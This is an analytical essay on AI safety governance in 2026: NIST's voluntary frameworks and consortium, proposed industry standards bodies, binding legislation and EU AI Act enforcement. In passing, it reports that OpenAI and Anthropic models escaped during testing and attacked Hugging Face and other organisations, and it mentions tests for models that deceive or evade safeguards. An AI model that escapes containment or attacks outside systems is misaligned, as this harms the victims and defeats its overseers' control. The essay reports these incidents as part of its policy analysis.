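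| Measure: check claims about capabilities with empirically validated methods | Ask doctors to compare summaries with the original records | How many records to check |
| Measure: avoid general conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests | Use records from several hospital departments | Which departments and which kinds of patient |
| Measure: verify sources and citations before and after release | Look up the record entries that the summary cites | What share to check, and how often |
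| Measure: evaluate performance in real-world scenarios | Try the tool on one ward, with a doctor checking each summary | How long the trial lasts |

A developer that did all this would learn a lot about its product. But one company could release a tool that makes an error in one of every thousand summaries, another could release a tool that makes an error in one of every twenty, and both could say they had followed the Profile. An outsider could check whether each company had set a threshold, but the Profile gives no basis for calling either threshold wrong.

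NIST can reasonably argue that no single error rate would suit every use, because an invented detail does no harm in a short story but may kill someone in a hospital. This supports setting separate standards for separate uses. Companies want help with this too. ITI asked for guidelines on setting risk thresholds and called the work critical.

The Profile also advises developers to plan tests for offensive cyber capabilities before they build highly capable models. It recommends having a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, though again each developer decides what is unacceptable.

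### The safety institute and its consortium

In late 2023, Biden's order also led NIST to create the US AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance, and the AI Safety Institute Consortium to bring in outside expertise. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models for testing. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the institute CAISI and put more weight on national security and on helping American companies compete. The name changed again, to CAISSI, after the "super intelligence" order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to 29 September 2026.

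NIST announced the consortium in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 November 2023 and invited organisations to apply. Work began in January 2024. In February, NIST published the first membership list, which had more than 200 members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as banks, universities, hospitals and civil society groups. Cohere was also on the list, but AI21 Labs and Elon Musk's xAI were not. Membership later passed 280.

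An applicant writes a letter describing the expertise, products, data or models it can contribute. NIST screens applicants and accepts those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Foreign organisations may apply but individuals may not, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

Each member then signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can share staff, equipment and know-how under the agreement, but it cannot pay the partner. The member must name everyone who will take part, including informal participants. The agreement governs research, and NIST does not describe any requirement that members use the results in their products.

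On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, asked existing members to sign amended agreements and invited new ones to apply. NIST (2026) expects to review applications about twice a year. It said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. NIST assigned the work to six task groups:

- The zero-draft group works on a future standard for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
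- The annotation group helps to build a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA.
- The evaluation methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as false reasoning and leaks of sensitive information, so that analysts can use language models with confidence.
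- The documentation group writes templates for recording what is in a dataset, model or system and how somebody tested it.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods of measuring those risks.

Only the last group is mainly about catastrophic misuse, and none is specifically about cyberattacks, although the testing groups' methods could apply to them. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, almost three years after the first announcement.

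### Zero drafts

NIST intends zero drafts to win the outside agreement that its own guidelines lack, without making a committee write a standard from scratch. It collects views from interested parties, writes as thorough a draft as it can and submits it to a private standards body, whose members can then amend the draft, vote on it or drop it.

One zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST published an outline in 2025 and asked for comments. Richards, writing for the Chamber, asked NIST to make adversarial testing a core part of the standard instead of an optional appendix. He also asked for more on AI agents that work without human oversight, for monitoring after release, and for a common severity scale so that companies could deal with the worst problems first.

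These requests would make the standard more demanding, which is evidence that business groups don't take part only to weaken a text. They also came from people with practical knowledge of how systems fail. But a group risks little by asking for a demanding standard that nobody has to follow, and the Chamber might have asked for less if the draft had been a regulation.

The zero-draft process has not yet proved fast. The Chamber commented on one draft in September 2025, and NIST was still setting up a consortium task group for it in May 2026. The draft goes to a private standards body after that. A company that wanted an agreed test for a model it planned to release in 2026 had to look elsewhere.

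### The precedent of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST has used this approach before. In 2013 President Obama ordered it to write a voluntary framework for protecting the computer systems behind critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST held workshops with industry and published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. The framework's five original functions were identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST added "govern" in a 2024 revision.

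The framework became widely known and probably widely used, even though no private company had to follow it. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations were using it in 2015 and forecast that 50% would be by 2020.

But these figures are weak evidence of voluntary adoption. The 50% was a forecast. "Using" the framework can mean rebuilding a security programme around it or only borrowing its headings for a board presentation, and NIST issues no certificates that would show how many organisations have adopted it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no method for measuring adoption in their sectors. Some of the use was also mandatory, because in 2017 Trump had ordered federal agencies to follow the framework.

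ITI, which supports NIST's approach to AI, pointed out another difference to the agency in 2024. A company could meet each part of the Cybersecurity Framework with an established international standard, but the AI framework did not yet have such standards for every category. A developer using the "measure" part of the AI framework may therefore find no agreed test, whereas a bank that adopted the 2014 cybersecurity framework was mostly organising work that security professionals already knew how to do.

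NIST is now connecting the two frameworks. KPMG described a preliminary draft that extends the cybersecurity framework to cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. The older framework should help most with securing AI systems, since protecting a model's files from thieves resembles protecting other valuable data. It helps much less with measuring what the model can do.

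The precedent supports the conclusion that companies will adopt a voluntary NIST framework in large numbers when it is flexible and the underlying practices exist. It offers little evidence about whether they would accept a test that could delay a product.

### Membership without adoption

The consortium has 280 members, so many organisations want to take part, but membership does not mean they are committed to what it produces. They may have joined to contribute, to learn what is coming or to monitor rivals.

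Early signs also suggested that many businesses weren't ready to adopt much. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a civil liberties group and a member of the consortium. Its *NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024) cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations felt they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risks well. The survey covered businesses in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers, which employ many specialists. They are more likely to be held back by unwillingness than by a lack of expertise.

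NIST can fairly reply that it does not present membership as compliance. Under the amended agreement, members may describe their role publicly only in a set paragraph, which states that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium. A developer can't advertise its membership as proof that its models are safe. The rule is a sensible protection against the "smoke screen" King and Lenox described.

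It also removes a reason for companies to make an effort. The consortium offers access to colleagues and early drafts but, unlike the clubs that Potoski and Prakash studied, no badge for companies that run the tests. It may well produce a good test, but the reward for using it would have to come from somebody else, such as a government buyer or an insurer.

Supporters might answer that taking part prepares companies to adopt the standards. Engineers who have spent a year designing a test know how to run it and may persuade their managers to use it. This is plausible, but would be more convincing if NIST asked members which of its methods they use and published the answers.

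### A change of president

NIST's priorities depend on the government of the day. The privacy group EPIC, which commented on two drafts of NIST's AI framework, credited NIST in *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) with covering more kinds of harm, including risks to racial equity. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) confirms the instruction and describes a revised framework as in progress. So the White House could order the removal of material that had gone through 18 months of public consultation, whether or not the people consulted had changed their minds.

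The consortium changed direction too. In 2024 CIO Dive described its mission as shaping good practice on red-teaming and guardrails. Since 2026 its aims have included wider adoption of American AI. It is awkward for one organisation to both promote a product and measure its dangers. The same tension appears in NIST's page on its laboratory, which calls it both a neutral convener and "an active voice for industry" on standards.

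Companies also have reason to dislike this. A developer that built its testing around the 2023 framework may find that the next edition drops some of the risks it tests for, and that a later president restores them.

Defenders of the agency can answer part of this criticism well. Voters chose the administration, and it is not obviously wrong for an elected government to set a public agency's priorities. The public would have less control over an industry body. The technical work has also changed less than the language around it. A method for counting successful break-ins doesn't depend on which party is in power, and NIST said that much of the consortium's earlier work would continue. The chemical and biological group is coming back.

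Zero drafts could offer further protection, because the White House can't edit a text once a private standards body has adopted it. But this protects only adopted texts, and an administration can still choose which drafts NIST writes.

### Who can afford to take part

NIST's comment rounds are easy to join because anyone can send in a letter, and the generative AI working group met online. EPIC's experience suggests that such letters can have some effect.

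Closer involvement costs much more. NIST can't pay consortium members under the research agreement, so a small charity has to cover its own staff time, while a large developer can assign a team. Even ITI, which represents some of the richest companies in the world, complained that standards meetings demand a significant investment in travel and time. The first consortium list included CDT, EPIC, the National Fair Housing Alliance and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, but it doesn't show how many hours each could spend on the drafts.

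The rules on public statements may also restrict campaigners more than companies. Members must get NIST's clearance before publishing opinion articles about the consortium. A civil liberties group can still criticise a developer or a law, but if it thought companies were weakening a test inside a task group, it would need NIST's permission to tell the public. Companies need some confidentiality before they will discuss their models' flaws in front of rivals, but this rule goes further than protecting trade secrets requires.

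CDT proposed that NIST actively recruit public-interest participants, help coordinate their input and encourage them to lead technical committees. NIST can do much of this while writing a zero draft. It has less influence once the draft reaches a private standards body, where the final wording may depend on who can keep sending people to meetings.

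## The case for an industry body with power over its members

NIST's consortium can't make a developer run a test, so some people want an industry organisation to set standards instead. Developers would fund and partly govern it, a government agency would supervise it, and it would have enough power to make its members comply. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

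### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees pay for it. Its staff examine every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also reviews changes to FINRA's rules.

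Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so FINRA does not have to persuade firms to join, and a firm it expels generally has to leave the business. Its examinations also make it harder for members to comply only on paper.

A 1938 law let brokers stay out of FINRA's predecessor, but it also let members refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

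Compulsory membership does not guarantee good supervision. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before the scheme collapsed. Courts also limit what a private body can do alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might need similar approval from a government agency before banning a model.

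### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body of this kind in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be enough to attract leading engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

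The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks and biological threats, and look for signs that it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months to begin with. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

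Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being released in the United States. Models below the threshold would remain exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger justified one. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

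The plan would start without the feature that makes FINRA effective. In the voluntary stage, a developer that skipped the review would lose little except the "significant prestige" that Hassabis expected frontier status to carry, and the leading developers are already famous. The compulsory stage would give them a much stronger reason to take part. In the free-riding example, a guaranteed penalty of more than 3 was enough to make a developer adopt the test, and losing the American market would hurt a leading developer far more than a few weeks of testing. But a private body can't bar anyone from that market without a law behind it. Hassabis wrote that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests worked, but getting that law passed is the hardest step.

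FINRA is also an odd model for this job. It has little involvement in approving new investment products, as Politico pointed out in a report described in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, whereas the AI body would exist mainly to check new products. FINRA has 3,000 members, so no single broker can easily dominate it. An AI body might have half a dozen, and could lose a large share of its budget if one left.

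Government supervision would reduce the antitrust risk, though. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that the exchange's members had fixed, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. If Congress gave an agency similar power over an AI body, a slowdown ordered by that body would be legally safer than one the companies arranged themselves. The precedent also gives smaller developers reason to worry, because the conduct it protected was price-fixing.

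### What Google would have developers certify

Google had published a more detailed and milder plan in June. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would pay for it, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, which at first would mean one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. NIST or FARO would then replace that figure with a definition based on what a model can do.

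Google argued that such a body could pay market salaries, hire people with security clearances and keep pace with the technology better than a traditional bureaucracy. The argument about pay is strong, because CAISI has only $10 million a year and developers compete for the same specialists. An industry-funded body wouldn't need Congress to approve its budget, but unless companies had to pay, it would depend on the continued goodwill of those it tested.

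Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk, the safeguards for each level, and how the developer would protect the model from theft and respond to serious incidents. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Once a year, an independent auditor hired by the developer would check whether the developer had followed its framework. Google called these audits "procedural". Once FARO had adopted common standards, auditors could judge the models themselves against them.

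Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run the cyberattack test and to delay any model that triples a novice's success rate. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and respected the limit, but not whether the limit was sensible. A rival that allowed a tenfold increase could pass the same audit. NIST's Generative AI Profile has the same weakness, but the audit would still improve on it, because an outsider could discover that the company had skipped a test it promised to run.

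Google also wanted protection for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, developers could respond to the findings before the report was final, and only FARO would receive the final version. Some secrecy is justified, since attackers could use a list of security flaws. But auditors who see only predefined documents may miss problems those documents leave out, and buyers and insurers can't favour the safer developer if they never see the results.

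It is unclear how much of this Google wants to be compulsory. It compared FARO to organisations that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary when he announced the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

### Anthropic's agency and OpenAI's testing centre

Two of Google's main competitors would give government a larger part, though they disagree about how much power it should have.

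Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. The reports would also cover substantially riskier models that a company used only internally, because a check before public release would miss them.

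A government agency could act if a developer failed to produce the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies would include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases the agency could restrict models already in use.

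Anthropic offered these powers as options and suggested limits on them. For example, the agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, or it might be unable to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, a developer with its paperwork in order could keep selling a dangerous model unless the developer or its evaluator admitted the danger, so it would matter a great deal who chose the evaluator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block a release from its first day.

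OpenAI proposes expanding CAISSI into the government's central testing body. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI has not addressed whether the unit should be able to halt a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that the evaluator in an earlier OpenAI proposal could not block a release. Expanding CAISSI has practical advantages because it already has staff, agreements with developers and links to the national laboratories. But without new powers, it would still depend on developers choosing to cooperate.

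| Proposal | Who would run it | Check on a new model | If the model proved dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A private body, mostly with industry money | The body tests it for up to 30 days | Nothing compulsory at first; later, no release in the US |
| Google | A private body with industry money | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | The developer applies its own limits |
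| Anthropic | A government agency, working with independent evaluators | The developer publishes test results, and an evaluator reviews its risk reports | The agency could seek fines or a ban |
| OpenAI | CAISSI | Federal staff test it | No stated power to stop the release |

The two Google plans would produce very different organisations. FARO would initially check whether a company kept its commitments, while Hassabis wanted a body that could test for itself what a model can do. His version is better suited to the cyberattack test, because a developer can follow its own procedure honestly and still get the answer wrong.

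### The talks of September 2026

By the summer, the White House was considering a FINRA-style body that would test models before wide release. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on the idea. None of the largest AI companies had endorsed the White House plan outright, although Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had written favourably about it.

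On 14 September CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed creating a standards body, and that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working on the idea with the other two (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The talks had started before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, so they were more than a hurried response to that week's alarm. The same week Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested a different arrangement, in which the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

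The administration was also considering a weaker option. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He preferred a body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film ratings system, and argued that its standards had prevented more intrusive government action. Film ratings work partly because many cinemas are reluctant to show unrated films. AI developers sell much of their work directly to customers, so a ratings scheme for models would need others, perhaps cloud companies or government buyers, to refuse unrated ones.

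As of early December 2026, no industry body has power over AI developers, whether on the FINRA model or any other. Pielemeier and colleagues were still comparing proposals in November. The White House accord of September does not give any such body the power to discipline its signatories.

### Meta's objection: the cost of a month

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke to Trump about the proposed regulator in the week of 17 August. The Next Web reported that Politico's sources gave different accounts of the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Trump had made the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position, only that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg later helped to inspire the September accord, according to *How Zuckerberg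 shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Ashley Gold, 2026).

His public argument is about China. In an August essay quoted by The Next Web, he argued that delaying a new model by as little as four weeks could seriously endanger America's lead. If an American developer is only three months ahead of a Chinese competitor, a 30-day review uses up a third of its lead. The competitor could meanwhile release its own model everywhere outside the United States without waiting for an American body. Meta would prefer that developers give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would then learn about a danger earlier, and nobody would have to hold back a finished product.

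This argument has some merit. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a review that began a month before release might have come too late to prevent it. Early access could also help the government prepare defences against a new hacking ability before criminals had it.

But 30-day reviews would probably set a developer back by less than a month per model. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and each one goes through a 30-day review. Every release arrives a month later than it would have, but releases still come three months apart, so the developer loses only one month of its lead in total. During the review, it could keep using the new model for its own research, and it could shorten the delay by running some of its own final checks at the same time. The loss would grow only if late releases slowed the next round of research, for example by reducing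 revenue. The Next Web noted that no public analysis has compared the drawbacks of a month's delay with its benefits.

Testing during training can't fully replace a final test either. Late in the process, developers train the model to follow instructions and use tools, which changes its abilities, and they add many of the safeguards. A partly trained model might fail a hacking task that the finished one can do. Early access would work better alongside a final test, which could be short if the early results were reassuring.

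### Cohere's objection: rules written by the largest competitors

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, the Canadian developer that wrote the 2022 recommendations with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he attacked the large American companies' plans. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them while asking for exceptions to competition law, which he called a cartel.

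Gomez gave two precedents. In 1975 the SEC, which needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital, recognised three rating firms. It never published criteria for how others could qualify, and the companies that issued the bonds paid for their own ratings. The SEC later recognised a few more firms, but mergers absorbed them, and 25 years later there were still only three. The firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. The other precedent was a European exemption from competition law in 1985. Carmakers had argued that cars were so complex and so important to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

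A standards body could unintentionally hurt smaller AI developers. Suppose a review costs $20 million in staff and computing time. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. The largest developers might also choose tests that suit the kind of model they sell, and any of their employees on the board might learn about a rival's unreleased product. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the major developers had been meeting the government in private about the rules for frontier models, so smaller companies already had reason to feel shut out.

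Hassabis and Anthropic can both reply that their plans would leave most small companies alone. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and Anthropic's spending and revenue thresholds would exclude any start-up of ordinary size. This is only partly convincing, because an exemption based on a model's ability ends when a small developer builds something good enough to threaten the leaders, which is when the leaders would most like to slow it down. The prestige Hassabis promised to frontier developers could also harm the exempt ones if a bank or hospital decided to buy only from companies with that title.

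Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. Still, a careful design can avoid the faults in his precedents. The SEC could have published its criteria in 1975, and Congress did create an open application process for rating firms in 2006. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, the SEC reviews FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal against penalties. An AI body with all these protections would be hard to call a cartel. The objection is much stronger against a body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up by themselves, with no agency overseeing it.

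### Who should choose the auditor

The rating firms also took their fees from the companies they graded, a fault that open membership would not have fixed. A developer that hires its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Anthropic called such switching "evaluator shopping" and suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high.

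The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution based on this idea. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors. An auditor that failed a model in the cyberattack test would have no reason to fear losing its next job, because the developer would have no say in who got it.

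The Federation of American Scientists preferred private auditors under government oversight partly because it thought recent Supreme Court decisions had made federal agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. NIST's experience with a change of president makes that worry reasonable, but it applies to the clearinghouse too. An administration that wanted lenient audits could pressure the officials who accredit and assign the auditors.

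The precedent from finance is discouraging. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating firms to certain securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never adopted an assignment system. Companies that benefit from choosing their examiners will probably resist losing that choice.

An opt-in clearinghouse would also miss the developers that most need an audit, unless buyers or insurers insisted on one. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including measurement standards and a duty to correct the problems found. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommended that governments accept the companies' offer of a standards body and add the missing enforcement, which in the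 United States would require Congress to act.

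## The case for binding law, with voluntary codes as a stopgap

Some people want Congress to supply that enforcement directly, by setting safety requirements for AI developers and penalties for breaking them. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for standards that the government sets and companies must follow. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), they called the companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward, but objected that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

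Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, wants governments to treat AI like any other technology. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he argued against inventing a new policy vocabulary for AI. American law requires drug companies and aircraft makers to test their products, so treating AI the same way would mean binding rules.

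Binding law has supporters in both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some people in the industry also doubt voluntary commitments. Researchers writing in Lawfare interviewed 49 technology executives and policymakers and found broad agreement that the current system is inadequate, but little agreement on what should replace it.

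### Why a promise may not be enough

Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who had no part in building it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. An Anthropic model attacked three other organisations during testing, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The people at risk often have no say in the codes either. Tech Policy Press's *How to avoid repeating the self regulatory fallacy with AI* criticised the near absence of academics and civil society from the talks behind the 2023 White House commitments.

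The earlier free-riding example counted only the developers' own gains. Suppose a stricter cyberattack test costs each developer 12. Each adoption still adds 1 to the payoff of all ten developers and also spares the public harm worth 50, so society gains 60 at a cost of 12. But if all ten developers adopt the test, each receives 10, pays 12 and ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had adopted it. Even an industry body that could punish every defector would reject the test, because its members would lose by it.

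Adoption would now be each developer's best choice, whatever its rivals did, only if it brought government contracts worth more than 11 or avoided a guaranteed penalty of more than 11. A legislature can set a penalty that high and apply it to every developer, including those that don't want government contracts.

Refusing to sign a code also carries no penalty of its own, so a code may miss the most careless developers. A company that has signed can back out, and it will be most tempted to when a rival takes the lead or a bad test result threatens an expensive launch. A company can't exit a law on its own, because legislators would have to repeal it, and they have to do that in public.

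Existing law gives voluntary promises some force. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's analysis, argued that the FTC could enforce the White House commitments. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, which may include publicly promising to test a model and then not testing it. However, it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a vague promise, and a company could avoid the charge by openly withdrawing the promise or never making one.

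### Codes as a first draft of law

In the milder version of this position, voluntary codes are useful but temporary. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* cites aviation, where decades of company experience and voluntary standards gradually became law. In his account, companies first write their own policies, then agree with governments on broad commitments. The industry learns which practices work, and legislators make those practices compulsory if too few companies follow them.

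Nobody yet knows the best way to run many safety tests, so a legislature that fixed the details now would probably get some wrong. A voluntary period lets developers discover that a test is too expensive, or that models can pass it without being safe, before anyone faces a fine.

The weakness of using voluntary codes as a stopgap is that nothing obliges a legislature to replace them with binding law. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* noted that the 2023 commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law that covers those issues.

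### The EU's code of practice

The European Union worked in the opposite order. It passed a law first and then commissioned a code explaining how to follow it.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. Article 53 requires all of these companies to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

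Article 55 does not specify which cyberattack test an engineer should run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill in such details. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and more than a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others commented. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025.

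The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter offers practical ways to comply with EU copyright law. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies that Article 55 covers.

A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must assess its models for loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, the developer would define levels of hacking ability in advance, explain which level it considers acceptable, run the test and report the result. It would still choose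 its own limit, as under Google's FARO plan, but would have to justify that limit to a regulator.

Companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can show that they comply by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These are the kind of members-only benefits that Potoski and Prakash described.

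### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Cohere signed too, although its chief executive later objected to rules written by the largest American developers. No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed examined it in 2025.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

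Meta refused to sign any part of the code, calling it too restrictive. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta had, however, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and it signed the White House accord in 2026. Neither was backed by law. Meta turned down only the EU code, which a regulator would use to judge its conduct. This pattern is a reason not to treat a signature on a purely voluntary code as evidence that a company would accept the same duties in law. It doesn't prove that Meta avoids promises with legal consequences, because the EU code was also longer and more detailed than the others.

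Meta's refusal also mattered less than it would have in the United States. The company lost an easy way to prove that it complies with the Act, but the Act still applies to it.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

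The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55. He had found the office "very cooperative" before August, but the requests suggested that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

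The Hugging Face break-in then became the office's first hard case. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In the same position, NIST would have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to send.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early December officials were preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

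The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption applies because both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU has a strong law for models on sale but a much weaker one for models still in the laboratory, as both of these were when they attacked other organisations.

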